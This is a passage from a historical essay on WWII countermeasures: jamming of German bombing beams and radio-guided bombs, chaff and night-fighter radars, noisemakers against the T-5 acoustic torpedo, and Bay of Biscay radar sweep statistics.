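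British analysts had also overrated the system's accuracy. The beam settings they decrypted were given to five seconds of arc, equivalent to an error of less than 13 feet at 100 miles, but the bombing was nowhere near as accurate. Another speaker at Price's seminar, who had surveyed for North Sea oil, pointed out that British and French maps disagreed by about 150 metres.

### Y-Gerät and the value of warning

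Y-Gerät used a single beam and measured the bomber's distance along it. A ground station sent a signal to the aircraft, a device on board sent it back, and the delay gave the distance. At the right distance, the station told the crew to drop their bombs.

Jones had several months' warning of this method. In November 1939 an anonymous letter to the British naval attaché in Oslo had described German experiments with this way of measuring range, although it did not mention beams. Jones guessed that the next system would combine it with beams. The British adapted an unused BBC television transmitter at Alexandra Palace in London to rebroadcast the ranging signal, which distorted the ground station's distance measurements. Weapons and Warfare's *THE "BERNHARD/BERNHARDINE" SYSTEM* compares this jammer, called Domino, to stealing a radar's range gate.

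According to Jones, the Germans found Y-Gerät jammed the first time they relied on it to mark a target. He gives no date, but places this after the defeat of X-Gerät in January 1941. His account of X-Gerät is a reason for some caution about this claim, since he was judging his own work and Price did not check the claim against German unit reports.

| | Knickebein | X-Gerät | Y-Gerät |
|---|---|---|---|
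| Main early sources | Document, prisoners, decrypts | Decrypts | Anonymous letter |
| First heavy use | August or September 1940 | 14 November 1940, as a marker for other bombers | Early 1941 |
| Jammer in place | By first heavy use | Same month, with the wrong tone | By first heavy use |
| Jamming effective, according to Jones | At once | After 7 to 11 weeks | At once |
| German evidence, according to Price | Crews heard the beam but avoided it | Four effective occasions | None given |

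The British took longest to counter X-Gerät, the second of the three beams, even though No. 80 Wing already had several months' experience of jamming. They knew how Knickebein and Y-Gerät worked before the Luftwaffe depended on them, but they were still measuring X-Gerät when the raids began, and one wrong value was enough to make the jammer useless.

### A bomb with a radio link

The Allies benefited much less from two years' warning of a German radio-controlled bomb. British intelligence received reports of its development from 1941, according to C.I.C. (1945), a US Navy magazine for the officers who ran ships' radar plots. The reports did not give the bomb's radio frequency. In August 1943 German aircraft attacked ships in the Bay of Biscay with the bomb, the Hs 293, which looked like a small aeroplane. Monash University's *Henschel Hs 293* dates its first success, the sinking of the British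 sloop Egret, to 27 August.

The aircraft released the bomb three to five miles from the ship, and a rocket accelerated it to about 325 knots. An operator watched a light in the bomb's tail and steered it by radio. The Fritz X, a heavier bomb dropped from a greater height, used the same radio equipment. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fritz X* dates the weapon's first real success to 9 September 1943, the day of the Allied landings at Salerno in Italy. Fritz X bombs sank the Italian battleship Roma and later put the British battleship Warspite out of action for six months. The US Navy estimated that nearly half of the bombs launched in this period hit their targets or damaged them with near misses.

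The control link used one of twenty frequencies between 48.1 and 50 MHz. Two tones, of 1,000 and 1,500 Hz, alternated about ten times a second, and the bomb turned left or right depending on which was dominant. Another pair controlled its climb and descent. To interfere, a jammer had to match both the radio frequency and one of these tones almost exactly. The bomb's aerial made jamming harder because it picked up signals from the aircraft above better than signals from the sea.

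The Allies suspected from what prisoners said that the bombs were radio-controlled, but they guessed that the control frequency was near 20 MHz. The first jammers were hastily improvised and covered that band. C.I.C. remarks that the jammers seemed to improve morale without affecting the bombs.

The Naval History and Heritage Command says that the Navy had jammers at sea by the end of September and quickly corrected the frequency. Judging by the dates in C.I.C., the correction seems to have taken about two months. Two American destroyer escorts, the Frederick C. Davis and the Herbert C. Jones, reached the Mediterranean on 15 October with receivers covering almost the whole radio spectrum, but even their jammers covered only 10 to 35 MHz. The control signal was transmitted only while a bomb was in the air, usually for less than a minute, so to pick it up the ships had to escort convoys and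 wait for an attack.

The attack came on 6 November, 71 days after the Egret sank, and both ships recorded signals between 48 and 50 MHz as men on deck watched the bombs. The crews then rebuilt their jammers. On 26 November, during a two-hour attack on another convoy, they picked up about twenty control signals and jammed many of them. Sailors on deck were certain that several bombs had gone out of control. This jamming was the first working counter, 91 days after the sinking.

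The Herbert C. Jones delayed jamming that day long enough to record one signal, which gave the Naval Research Laboratory the tones it needed. The laboratory then sent a one-kilowatt jammer to each of the two ships before the landings at Anzio in late January 1944. Over 48 days there, the ships intercepted and jammed more than a hundred control signals. Bombs still hit several ships. C.I.C. reports that the percentage of hits fell sharply but gives no figures.

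By early spring the Navy had eight more powerful jammers and gave every important Mediterranean convoy an escort equipped with them. After that, no radio-controlled bomb hit a ship in a convoy with such an escort. Effective jamming therefore began between late January and early spring 1944, five to seven months after the Egret sank. Finding the signal took the first half of that time, and building enough jammers took the rest.

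The ships found the frequency for the November jamming by listening, so it cannot have come from captured bombs. C.I.C. says that several unexploded bombs helped engineers to design suitable jammers and techniques, but it gives no dates for the captures. British engineers also targeted the receiver's intermediate frequency, the fixed frequency to which most radios convert an incoming signal. It was 3 MHz whichever of the twenty frequencies was in use. Naval Gazing's *German Guided Bombs Part 4* describes a jammer that transmitted at 47 and 50 MHz, so that the two signals would mix inside the bomb and produce 3 MHz. The Americans distrusted the method because it depended on having identified the intermediate frequency correctly.

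The Allies found no sign that Germany moved the radio link out of its original band. The Naval History and Heritage Command writes that the Germans soon took steps against the jamming, which may mean changes of tactics or of frequency within the band. About twenty guided bombs fell during the landings in southern France in August 1944, and one hit a ship. That hit rate is far below the one at Salerno, even allowing for the near misses included in the Salerno figure, but the Luftwaffe was also much weaker by then. It last used the bombs on 19 August. The Allies therefore had between four and seven months to exploit the link, a period that ended because Germany stopped using the bombs.

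### Lichtenstein and the Ju 88 at Dyce

Intelligence about German night defences was harder to get. German bombers had crashed in Britain all through 1940, with their equipment, documents and crews, but German night fighters normally stayed over their own territory, so Jones had to rely on photographs, agents and intercepted radio. He guessed that a small radar called Würzburg might be controlling the night fighters. His staff found a speck on a photograph that led to a commando raid at Bruneval on the French coast, and the raiders brought back parts of the radar.

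Lichtenstein was the German night fighters' onboard radar. Towards the end of 1942, when Germany was fitting it in large numbers, the RAF sent out an aircraft as bait for a night fighter so that an operator could record the radar's transmission. The fighter attacked eleven times and wounded nearly all the crew, but they brought back the measurements.

Serrate, a receiver that let a British fighter home on the transmissions of German Lichtenstein radar, was more likely based on the recorded signals than on a captured set. In May 1943 a German crew landed a Ju 88 at Dyce in Scotland. The RAF Museum, which now has the aircraft, says that its Lichtenstein was the first set of that type to fall into British hands. Serrate went into action only weeks later, on the night of 14 June, but the historian Martin Streetly told the Royal Air Force Historical Society that No. 141 Squadron had begun to receive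 aircraft with Serrate early in 1943. The captured set could at most have confirmed details of the design.

Serrate detected far more fighters than it helped to destroy. By early September the squadron had flown 233 sorties and made 1,180 contacts. Its crews followed 490 of them, picked up 108 on their own radar, and saw 33. They claimed 13 aircraft destroyed and lost three of their own. The RAF had read the enemy's signal correctly and gained a new way to find night fighters, but the Beaufighter lacked range and its radar was poor at holding a turning target.

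### Chaff, known to both sides

Chaff did not depend on a captured night fighter either. The RAF's first strips were 30 centimetres long, half the wavelength of a Würzburg at about 500 MHz. Lichtenstein worked on a similar wavelength, so the same strips could confuse both. About 2,000 strips gave the echo of a heavy bomber.

The Chiefs of Staff authorised chaff in April 1942. In May, Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, warned what would happen to British radar if Germany used it too, and the Air Ministry postponed its use. The head of Fighter Command agreed with the delay. In December, Jones learned from an intercepted message that the Germans already knew about chaff and were afraid to use it themselves. Using it would therefore not have given away a secret, but the RAF waited another seven months. Bomber Command did not firmly ask for chaff until April 1943, production took time,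 and Churchill overruled the Home Secretary's objections only on 15 July. The RAF first dropped chaff over Hamburg on the night of 24 July.

The people who feared retaliation were partly right. German aircraft dropped chaff over Britain on the night of 7 October 1943, 75 days after Hamburg. According to the CIA notes, the official British view was that the first raids with chaff did little harm because the crews dropped too little of it and dropped it badly. On 28 January 1944, during the heaviest raid of a short new campaign against Britain, chaff seriously affected the radars that guided British fighters. In this case, the delay between knowing the rule and using the counter depended mainly on what each side thought it would lose.

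RAF losses rose after the very low figure of the first night over Hamburg. The RAF lost 17 aircraft in the second raid and 27 in the third, from forces of about the same size. On 17 August, 24 days after the first chaff drop, it lost 40 of about 600 over Peenemünde. Jack Furner, who was flying bombers that summer, told the Royal Air Force Historical Society that German operators had learned to pick out real aircraft by their speed, since chaff drifts with the wind. Night fighters also stopped relying on close direction from the ground and hunted more freely. From November 1943 to March 1944, the RAF lost about 600 aircraft in some 10,000 sorties in the campaign against Berlin, a loss rate of 6 per cent, which was slightly higher than before Hamburg.

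Chaff still obscured the old radars during those months. But most of the reduction in losses had disappeared within a month because the Germans changed tactics, well before most of their fighters had a new radar.

### SN-2 and the landing at Woodbridge

The new radar, SN-2, worked at about 90 MHz, a wavelength of 3.3 metres. A strip cut for Würzburg was less than a fifth of the length needed to give a strong echo on SN-2. The existing version of Serrate also became useless, because its receiver could not pick up SN-2. Streetly dates the Luftwaffe's switch to June and July 1944, when Serrate contacts almost ceased. No. 141 Squadron had seven in all of July. British crews felt the effect in those months, but the first sets must have been flying earlier, since no air force could refit all its night fighters at once. The full lag is therefore longer than these dates suggest.

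At 4.25 a.m. on 13 July 1944, a Ju 88 landed at Woodbridge in Suffolk. Its pilot had flown in the opposite direction from the one he intended, thought he was near Berlin, and was almost out of fuel. Aircrew Remembered's *German Ju 88 Lands at RAF Woodbridge* reproduces the Air Intelligence report of 16 July. Within those three days, inspectors had identified the SN-2 radar and its approximate frequency. They had also found a receiver, the FuG 227 or Flensburg, which they described as a new installation for homing on Allied radar such as Monica.

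Monica was a small radar in the tail of British bombers that warned of fighters behind. German night fighters could home on its signals with a receiver called Flensburg, which the British had not suspected. How long German crews had been using Flensburg is uncertain, because the British record begins with the captured receiver. Price says that the RAF promptly withdrew Monica from its bombers once it understood what Flensburg was for. The website Back to Normandy says that the captured SN-2 radar let scientists find a way to jam it within weeks.

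Neither account gives the exact day when the new chaff was introduced or Monica was removed. The only exact interval is the three days to the inspectors' report. The new chaff probably followed within weeks. The removal of Monica may have been quicker, because it required no new equipment and some bombers could get a similar warning from their ground-mapping radar. Germany could also home on that radar with another receiver, Naxos, which it built after recovering one of the radars from a wreck at Rotterdam.

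Replacing Serrate took much longer. A new version that could home on SN-2 reached No. 157 Squadron in January 1945, about six months after the landing. Both counters used the frequency learned from the same specimen, but restoring chaff meant cutting longer strips in a factory, while the new Serrate needed fighters to carry it and a different receiver in each one.

### What the changes did to losses

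In his official despatch, Sir Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, declined to estimate the number of aircraft that countermeasures had saved. He observed that the loss rate had been rising until September 1944, though it dropped sharply each time a new device came in, then climbed again as the Germans learned to counter it. Price estimates that countermeasures saved about a thousand bombers over the whole war, but he says nobody can know which aircraft would have been shot down without them.

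The weeks after Woodbridge are especially hard to interpret. The RAF changed its chaff and removed Monica at about the same time, and more jamming aircraft were coming into use. The Allied armies were also advancing across France and Belgium, which disrupted the German defences, and the bombing of oil plants was leaving the night fighters short of fuel and trained crews. A fall in losses that autumn could have come from any of these. To separate their effects, an analyst would need comparable raids with and without each change, and the RAF had no reason to send crews out with a known weakness to find out.

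According to the Canadian official history, Bomber Command's own analysts wrongly believed in late 1944 that the German air defences had fallen into "hopeless confusion and impotence". The losses in a raid on Bochum contradicted them, though they could have dismissed those losses as a lucky hit by the Germans.

By late summer 1944, interference on the older British night-fighter radar had become so bad that the RAF was wrongly convinced the Germans were jamming it. No. 100 Group, which flew support for the bombers, retuned all of these sets to 188 MHz, but this did not help.

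## Trials and calculations on the German acoustic torpedo

The German T-5 torpedo steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers, and the Allied decoy was a louder noisemaker towed behind the ship. The Allies had the decoy in production about two months before U-boats first used the T-5 in a large attack, but they could not fully explain why it worked until after the war. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a chapter of the American study *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II*, is the best source. It records what the analysts believed at each stage, including what they got wrong.

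### A decoy ready before the first attack

Early in 1943, intelligence indicated that Germany was producing an acoustic torpedo and had tested it successfully the previous summer. The Allies were developing similar weapons, so they had some idea of what to expect. They also had a suitable noisemaker, already used to sweep acoustic mines, with two parallel steel bars that knocked together as water flowed between them. It was much louder than a ship at every frequency above 1 kHz, so its designers did not need to know which frequency the torpedo used. They did need to make it last for several hours at 10 knots or more.

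By May the British estimated that the torpedo ran at 20 knots, turned in a circle of about 100 yards' radius and might detect a ship 1,000 yards away. They also suspected that it was insensitive to sound from behind, because its designers would want to shut out the noise of its own propellers. The British therefore designed Foxer, a pair of noisemakers towed 200 yards astern and about 100 yards apart. The American version, FXR, was a single noisemaker and was in production by July.

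The torpedo's hydrophones, or underwater microphones, were in its nose, but the American design assumed that the torpedo detected sound equally well from every direction. That summer, prisoners seemed to confirm this assumption when they wrongly said that the hydrophones were along the torpedo's sides.

Prisoners also said, correctly, that the torpedo was meant mainly for escorts, the warships that guarded convoys. The Allies had not considered this, because escorts had never been a major target. They were small, fast and agile, and often headed straight for the U-boat. The analysts had also doubted that a torpedo could be quiet enough to home at 20 knots. But a homing torpedo only has to pass near its target, and fast ships are louder and so easier to detect. The Allies now needed noisemakers that worked at higher speeds than merchant ships required.

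The German navy tried hard to keep the weapon secret. According to *Technical Intelligence From Allied Communications Intelligence*, a history by the US Navy codebreaking organisation OP-20-G, U-boat crews learned of their orders only shortly before the first operation, and commanders had to disguise the firing angle in their reports. These precautions came too late, because intercepted messages had already revealed what kind of torpedo it was.

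On the night of 19 September 1943, a torpedo blew the stern off HMS Lagan while the ship was hunting a U-boat near convoy ON 202. An earlier chapter of the American study, *Aircraft Defeat U-boats Attempted Come-back and Force Adoption of Maximum Submergence*, treats this attack as the first sign of the new weapon. Over the next three days, U-boats sank six merchant ships and three escorts from ON 202 and a second convoy, ONS 18. Acoustic torpedoes hit Lagan and at least two of the escorts that sank. On 23 September the Admiralty issued a full assessment of the torpedo, with tactical advice and a report on Foxer.

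Seventeen days after the first attack, one complete escort group had Foxer. Wartime analysts wrote that escorts were generally fitted with it by the end of 1943, though in a popular account every transatlantic escort had it by the end of September. The larger American escorts were still receiving an improved FXR in January 1944.

The starting date is also uncertain. An earlier and slower model, the T-4, entered service in early 1943 according to Uboatarchive, and a prisoner said his U-boat had sailed on 20 July with three of them. If any U-boat fired a T-4 at a ship, this kind of torpedo was first used in combat before the September battle, perhaps several months before.

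### How the torpedo chose a direction

The torpedo ran straight for the first 500 metres before responding to sound, so that it would not turn back on the U-boat. Its hydrophones fed two electrical channels, one more sensitive to sound from the left and the other to sound from the right. The rudder's position depended on the ratio between the two channels' voltages. A rule based on absolute voltage would have failed, because a ship's noise is far stronger at 50 yards than at 1,000.

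Engineers measure such ratios in decibels. A difference of 6 decibels means one voltage is twice the other, and 20 decibels means it is ten times as large. The analysts assumed that sound lost 6 decibels each time its distance from the source doubled.

Allied researchers had no specimen in the autumn of 1943, so they worked out what rule a sensible designer would have chosen. Under that rule, the rudder would go hard over when the signal in one channel exceeded the other by about 3 decibels, and stay there until the other channel was stronger by the same amount. Stray noise would move the rudder if the margin were smaller, while a larger margin would mean the torpedo had to come closer before it responded to a ship.

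The rudder had to stay over because a torpedo fired from ahead of a ship usually cannot turn sharply enough to hit the ship on its first pass. After it passes the stern, the ship is behind it, where its hydrophones are least sensitive. If the torpedo straightened out then, it would never find the ship again. With its rudder still over, it circles until the ship is ahead of it again.

An example from the analysis shows how a decoy can draw the torpedo away from a ship. In this example, the ship's noise produces 2 decibels in the right channel and minus 12 in the left, measured against an arbitrary standard. The right channel leads by 14 decibels, so the torpedo turns right, towards the ship. A noisemaker on the other side, 10 decibels louder than the ship, produces 8 decibels in the left channel and minus 3 in the right. The analysts combined the sounds in each channel by squaring the voltages,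 adding them and taking the square root, which gives about 8 decibels on the left and 3.2 on the right. The left channel now leads by almost 5 decibels, so the torpedo turns towards the noisemaker.

### One noisemaker or two

The analysts drew pursuit curves and turning circles on templates and used them to trace a torpedo's path relative to the moving ship. The noisemaker was loud enough to attract any working torpedo from a mile or more away. But the torpedo would usually miss it, circle round, fall behind and eventually approach it from directly astern. It would then pass over the noisemaker and head straight for the ship.

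If a ship makes 12 knots with a noisemaker 190 yards astern, a 20-knot torpedo gains on both at 8 knots and takes 42 seconds to get from the noisemaker to the ship. Suppose the noisemaker is 12 decibels louder than the ship. When the torpedo is 20 yards past the noisemaker, the ship is still 170 yards ahead. The noisemaker is then 8.5 times closer than the ship, which adds almost 19 decibels to its 12-decibel advantage, so its sound reaches the torpedo about 31 decibels stronger than the ship's.

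If the torpedo detects sound equally well from all directions, one noisemaker is enough. The ship's noise is too weak to matter, so the torpedo turns back towards the noisemaker, falls behind and begins another approach. If the torpedo detects nothing from astern, the ship's noise is the only signal left, and the torpedo follows it to a hit however loud the noisemaker is.

The analysts expected a real torpedo to fall between these extremes, with its sensitivity astern about 30 decibels below its maximum. Once the noisemaker was astern, its 31-decibel advantage over the ship would shrink to almost nothing, but its sound would enter both channels equally. Even at the torpedo's most sensitive angle, the ship's noise would raise one channel by only about 2.7 decibels, just too little to move the rudder. The torpedo would keep turning in the same direction as when it crossed the noisemaker. On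 a circle of 100 yards' radius, it would get only about 24 yards ahead of the noisemaker before it began to fall behind.

The analysts followed the whole turn with their templates and also found that 12 decibels was enough. But the margin was thin, and they wanted several more decibels because reports conflicted on whether factory-made noisemakers were as loud as specified.

Towing two noisemakers side by side removed most of this uncertainty. As a torpedo passed over one, the other would be about 100 yards away on its beam, so even a torpedo completely insensitive astern would turn towards the second noisemaker before getting too close to the ship. But Foxer was difficult to produce, awkward to launch, and made a ship harder to manoeuvre. The United States decided to keep the single FXR and to review that decision against each new piece of evidence.

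Neither arrangement could protect a ship that was in the torpedo's path to the noisemaker. According to the calculations, this could happen if the U-boat was within about 3 degrees of dead ahead, so a ship could avoid it by never steering straight at a U-boat.

### From a prisoner's description to captured torpedoes

In mid-October 1943 a prisoner gave a detailed and apparently accurate description of the T-4, including the two forward-facing hydrophones in its liquid-filled plastic nose. Engineers built a copy of the nose, and by late January 1944 their measurements had shown that its sensitivity astern was at most 28 decibels below its maximum, which favoured using a single noisemaker.

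The measurements also suggested a new danger. The two channels overlapped so much that the rudder might need a difference of 7 decibels to work reliably. In that case, a torpedo passing close to the ship might circle towards her before the noisemaker could regain control. The US Navy therefore told ships to keep any U-boat more than 20 degrees off the bow.

British knowledge was no more complete. *German U-boat Torpedoes and Mines*, a British assessment apparently from early 1944, puts the operating frequency at probably between 1 and 50 kHz. It calls the details of the acoustic control uncertain, but recommends two noisemakers as much better than one. Escorts had been towing noisemakers for months by then.

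In early June 1944 an American group led by the escort carrier Guadalcanal captured the submarine U-505 with two T-5s aboard. Measurements of these torpedoes showed that several estimates based on the copied T-4 nose were wrong for the T-5.

| | Copied T-4 nose | T-5 from U-505 |
|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive frequency | About 5 kHz | About 27.5 kHz |
| Loss of sensitivity astern | At most 28 decibels | 42 decibels |
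| Difference needed to move the rudder | Perhaps 7 decibels | About 2 decibels for ship noise |

The mistake about frequency was harmless, because the latest American noisemaker, FXR Mk 4, was 20 to 25 decibels louder than a typical escort at 5 kHz and about 30 decibels louder at 27.5 kHz. The torpedo's poor sensitivity astern was more worrying, because if it passed over a single noisemaker, the ship's noise might now be enough to draw it on to a hit. But the danger behind the 20-degree rule had disappeared, because the two channels were well separated.

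### The trials of October 1944

In October the Americans recorded 20 runs with the captured torpedoes. For most of the runs, they chose the setting and course most likely to produce a hit from astern. FXR Mk 4 gave good protection. The older Mk 2 protected equally well except in one run, when its output was erratic.

No torpedo passed directly over a noisemaker, so the danger that had worried the analysts for a year never arose. As each torpedo approached, it swung widely from side to side, often until the noisemaker was on its beam. These swings slowed its advance so much that it could not overtake a noisemaker towed at 15 knots or more. In three runs at a ship without a noisemaker, the torpedo swung much less.

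Nobody could explain this weaving until engineers completed a study of the torpedo's circuits after the war. The rudder moved only when the signals in the torpedo's two channels differed by enough, and the engineers found that the difference required depended on the kind of sound. For a ship's fairly steady noise, 2 or 3 decibels were enough. The noisemaker's knocking bars produced sharper peaks, and between about 800 and 30 yards from an FXR Mk 4 the torpedo needed a difference of more than 12 decibels. The sensitivities of the two channels never differed by that much at any angle, so the rudder could not respond. The torpedo kept turning until the noisemaker was so far to one side that the signal weakened, and then it swung back.

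The weaving increased the risk when a U-boat fired from almost dead ahead. A torpedo fired from 11 degrees off the bow hit the ship, while three fired from about 20 degrees missed by at least 100 feet. The 20-degree rule was therefore still wide enough, although the Navy had introduced it to prevent a different kind of hit.

The noisemaker worked despite so many errors because its design required very little knowledge of the torpedo. Any torpedo that steers by propeller noise has to respond to some of the frequencies a ship produces, and the noisemaker's bars were louder than a ship at nearly all of them. The British jammer at Coventry, by contrast, had to imitate a particular signal, so one wrong tone made it fail. The analysts had also deliberately left the torpedo's detection range out of the design, so the noisemaker did not depend on it. The British assessment put this range at about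 300 yards for an escort at 15 knots, but one torpedo in the trials turned towards a 16-knot ship from about 1,500 yards. If the larger figure was typical, ships that relied on turning aside early, a tactic called the step-aside, would have been in serious danger.

Luck also played a part, because nobody had designed the noisemaker to make the torpedo weave. Both captured T-5s had round noses. Another version had a flat nose and a different amplifier, and it might have reacted differently. When the British approved a single noisemaker in December 1944, they towed it 400 yards astern as a precaution. The war ended before anyone ran trials with the flat-nosed version.

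### Hits without a count of misses

The American analysts classified 51 torpedoings as probable T-5 hits.

| Circumstances | Escorts | Merchant ships |
|---|---|---|
| Towing a noisemaker | 7 | 0 |
| Moving at less than 9 knots | 3 | 1 |
| Probably using no countermeasure | 22 | 18 |
| Total | 32 | 19 |

Of the seven ships towing noisemakers, three had CAT, the Canadian version. Two had British single noisemakers in poor condition, one had FXR Mk 2, and one had FXR Mk 4. In at least two cases, the ship was probably on the torpedo's path to the noisemaker.

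*Aircraft Defeat U-boats Attempted Come-back* concludes that noisemakers were undoubtedly effective, because few of the ships hit were towing one that worked properly. The table cannot prove this, because it does not show how many acoustic torpedoes U-boats fired at ships with noisemakers. Seven hits would be a poor result for the noisemakers if U-boats had fired 20, and a good one if they had fired 200. The Allies did not know the number, because a torpedo that circled a noisemaker until its battery ran out usually left no trace. It is also not known how many of the misses were duds, which were probably common in such a new and complicated weapon.

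Analysts could not be certain which hits came from acoustic torpedoes. They had to judge from the circumstances, including whether the damage was near the stern. T-5s often hit there, which may be why only 44 per cent of the escorts they hit sank, compared with 84 per cent of those hit by other torpedoes.

German claims were much higher. After the September battle, a German order claimed 12 escorts sunk, but the true number was three. Uboataces, a website on U-boats, explains that a U-boat had to dive deep after firing, so its crew could easily mistake a premature explosion for a hit. In January 1945 the Japanese naval attaché in Berlin reported that 43 per cent of acoustic torpedoes had hit.

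Later counts supply the missing total of T-5s used in the war. NavWeaps' *Torpedoes* puts it at about 640, and another count at about 650. The second count also gives 77 ships sunk, but the percentages in the Allied record imply only about 29 (14 escorts and 15 merchant ships). Some of the difference may come from sinkings that the Allies attributed to ordinary torpedoes, and some from German claims that nobody corrected.

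Fifty-one hits from 640 torpedoes is a hit rate of 8 per cent, while 77 ships would make it 12 per cent. The attaché's figure of 43 per cent is clearly too high, since it would mean about 275 hits, more than five times the Allied figure. None of these rates measures the noisemaker's effect, because they combine shots at ships with and without one. The German Admiralty kept a punched card for each torpedo a U-boat fired, and the American analysts hoped to use these cards after the war. Even a full set would leave out torpedoes from U-boats that never returned. NavWeaps adds that many technical records were lost with the experimental station at Gotenhafen.

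### When the noisemakers took effect

The torpedo had very little success in October 1943, but noisemakers can explain only a small part of that, because few escorts had them. Convoys were avoiding the U-boats, aircraft were sinking many of them, and U-boat crews were attacking less aggressively. Escorts had also begun to use the step-aside maneuver.

The number of hits gives no clear date either. The analysts discuss 14 hits on escorts up to the end of May 1944. If those were all the hits in that period, another 18 followed in the remaining eleven months of the war, which is about the same monthly rate. U-boats may have been firing more torpedoes with a smaller share of them hitting, but there is no way to check without monthly totals.

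German evidence suggests the countermeasure took effect later. Uboataces reports that Admiral Dönitz, the head of the German navy, began to doubt the torpedo in spring 1944. Intercepted messages from the second half of that year show that its results declined, which OP-20-G attributes to noisemakers and harder conditions for U-boats. The exploitation lag was therefore about three and a half months if measured to the countermeasure's widespread fitting, and at least nine months if measured to a visible decline in the torpedo's results.

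Germany apparently first responded by changing its tactics. Analysts heard of an order not to fire a T-5 near a noisemaker unless the U-boat was almost in the target's wake. If commanders obeyed it, noisemakers protected some ships by preventing shots, which a count of torpedoes fired would not show. Germany also developed an improved torpedo, the T-11, that was harder for noisemakers to divert, but surrendered before using it in combat. By then the T-5 had been in use for more than nineteen months, and the Allies had been able to exploit its logic for ten to sixteen of them.

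## Monthly statistics from the Bay of Biscay: airborne radar against U-boats

From 1942 to early 1944, Allied aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay for U-boats travelling between their French bases and the Atlantic. The British used two kinds of radar in turn, and the Germans introduced a warning receiver to detect each one. Sightings fell sharply about four months after the British began radar attacks at night, as the first receiver came into use. The second receiver took about a year to become useful, and for roughly half of that year the German navy was looking for the wrong cause. Monthly records from both sides can be used to estimate how quickly each change lost its effect, but the estimate is much less reliable than it looks.

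### Sightings, flying hours and U-boats present

A monthly count of sightings is a poor measure of how well aircraft searched, because it rises with more flying and with more U-boats. Wartime analysts corrected for both by using the operational sweep rate. McCue (1990), in *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay*, recalculated it with U-boat numbers from the war diary of Admiral Dönitz:

sweep rate = (sightings × area) ÷ (flying hours × average number of U-boats present)

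In June 1942 aircraft flew 2,600 hours over the Bay and made 26 sightings, one for every 100 hours. On average there were 5.23 U-boats in 130,000 square miles, or one in every 24,900. Dividing 24,900 by 100 gives a sweep rate of 249 square miles per hour. A searcher who missed nothing would have made as many sightings by covering that much sea each hour.

The accuracy of the result depends on the count of U-boats. Wartime analysts thought U-boats crossed the Bay faster than they did, so they estimated that an average of three were in the Bay that June, which would make the sweep rate 433.

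The sweep rates and crossing times in this table follow from McCue's monthly figures. The crossing time is the average number of U-boats present, multiplied by the hours in the month and divided by the number of crossings.

| Month | Flying hours | Sightings | U-boats present | Sweep rate | Average crossing, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1942 | 800 | 10 | 5.13 | 317 | 67 |
| June 1942 | 2,600 | 26 | 5.23 | 249 | 60 |
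| September 1942 | 4,100 | 39 | 5.80 | 213 | 60 |
| October 1942 | 4,100 | 18 | 9.39 | 61 | 80 |
| January 1943 | 3,130 | 10 | 6.77 | 61 | 58 |
| March 1943 | 4,600 | 42 | 11.45 | 104 | 72 |
| May 1943 | 5,350 | 98 | 11.35 | 210 | 75 |
| July 1943 | 8,700 | 81 | 10.29 | 118 | 99 |
| August 1943 | 7,000 | 7 | 5.52 | 24 | 96 |
| November 1943 | 7,000 | 7 | 8.30 | 16 | 136 |
| January 1944 | 5,000 | 22 | 11.32 | 51 | 87 |

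### Metric radar and the Metox receiver

Allied aircraft began using ASV, a sea-search radar with a wavelength of about 1.5 metres, early in 1941. The radar lost its target in the last mile, so at first it was of little use for attacks at night, when most U-boats surfaced to charge their batteries. The Leigh Light, a searchlight mounted under a bomber, solved this problem. Regular night patrols with the light and the improved ASV Mark II began in June 1942.

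According to McCue, the Germans had already taken a Mark II radar from a bomber that crashed in Tunisia that spring. They had understood the principle since the start of the war and had built similar equipment, but they did not conclude that the Allies were using radar against U-boats until the summer. They then adapted a French receiver, which they named Metox after one of its makers.

If the distance between an aircraft and a U-boat doubles, the radar pulse reaching the U-boat falls to a quarter of its strength, but the echo reaching the aircraft falls to a sixteenth. A U-boat with a Metox receiver could therefore detect the aircraft and dive before the aircraft detected it.

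McCue dates the first Metox sets to July 1942 in one place and September in another. The sweep rate fell from 213 in September to 61 in October, although aircraft flew the same number of hours. This supports September as the start of any large effect. If Metox caused the fall, its exploitation lag was about four months from the start of the night patrols, or roughly twenty months from the first use of metric radar.

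Sternhell and Thorndike (1946), in *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II*, doubted that the radar-warning receiver was itself responsible for the decline. Their chapter *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures* reports that off Trinidad, between August and December 1942, the sweep rate of aircraft using radar fell from 507 to 95. The rate for aircraft without radar also fell, from 526 to 106, although a radar-warning receiver should have reduced only the rate for aircraft using radar.

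They suggest that the Leigh Light had frightened U-boats in the Bay into surfacing by day, which was more dangerous, and that Metox gave crews the confidence to surface at night again. In October U-boats took 80 hours to cross instead of 60, probably because they spent more time submerged. But this cannot explain the fall in the sweep rate for the whole winter, because by January they were crossing in 58 hours and the rate was still 61. Metox probably caused much of the fall, partly through what crews believed about it.

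The British replied with ASV Mark III, a radar with a wavelength of 10 centimetres, which Metox could not detect. It entered service in the Bay in February and March 1943, and McCue considers its introduction complete by April. The Germans therefore had four to six months to exploit the older radar. The British could change wavelength so soon because they had begun work on the new technology well before Metox appeared. The strapped magnetron, which made the change possible, was almost three years old.

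### Who knew about the Rotterdam radar

Early in February 1943, the Germans found an H2S, a 10-centimetre ground-mapping radar, in a British Stirling bomber that had crashed near Rotterdam. Bauer (2009) writes in *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* that within two weeks the Germans had set up a committee of experts with far-reaching powers. The committee first met on 22 February, so Sternhell and Thorndike's date of March for the capture is too late.

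The German navy learned of the find quickly. On 2 February it had noted with satisfaction in its war diary that Allied aircraft were doing badly against U-boats with warning receivers. Barely three weeks later, according to *Horchtag*, a web study of German radar and listening flights, the head of naval ordnance reported on a radio device from a captured English aircraft. The device was almost certainly the Rotterdam set.

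On 7 March the commander of U-156 reported a new kind of radar and very accurate attacks without a searchlight, and said that Metox was useless. By then different parts of the navy held the two facts needed, but U-boat Command did not connect them until September. According to OP-20-G, the navy's director of communications still wrote in July that the Allies' new location methods had proved impossible to intercept.

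Sternhell and Thorndike call this six-month delay unexplained. One reason may be that the captured radar came from a bomber, so it did not prove that aircraft hunting U-boats carried the same kind. The Germans had no such proof until November, when a Wellington carrying a Mark III radar, a Leigh Light and a depth charge crashed in France.

Metox could also mislead crews when it gave no warning, since a crew that trusted the receiver could easily conclude that an attacking aircraft had no radar. On 30 May, U-196 reported that aircraft "without radar" had flown at it twice in the dark. Reports like this drew attention away from the radar explanation even as the evidence for it grew.

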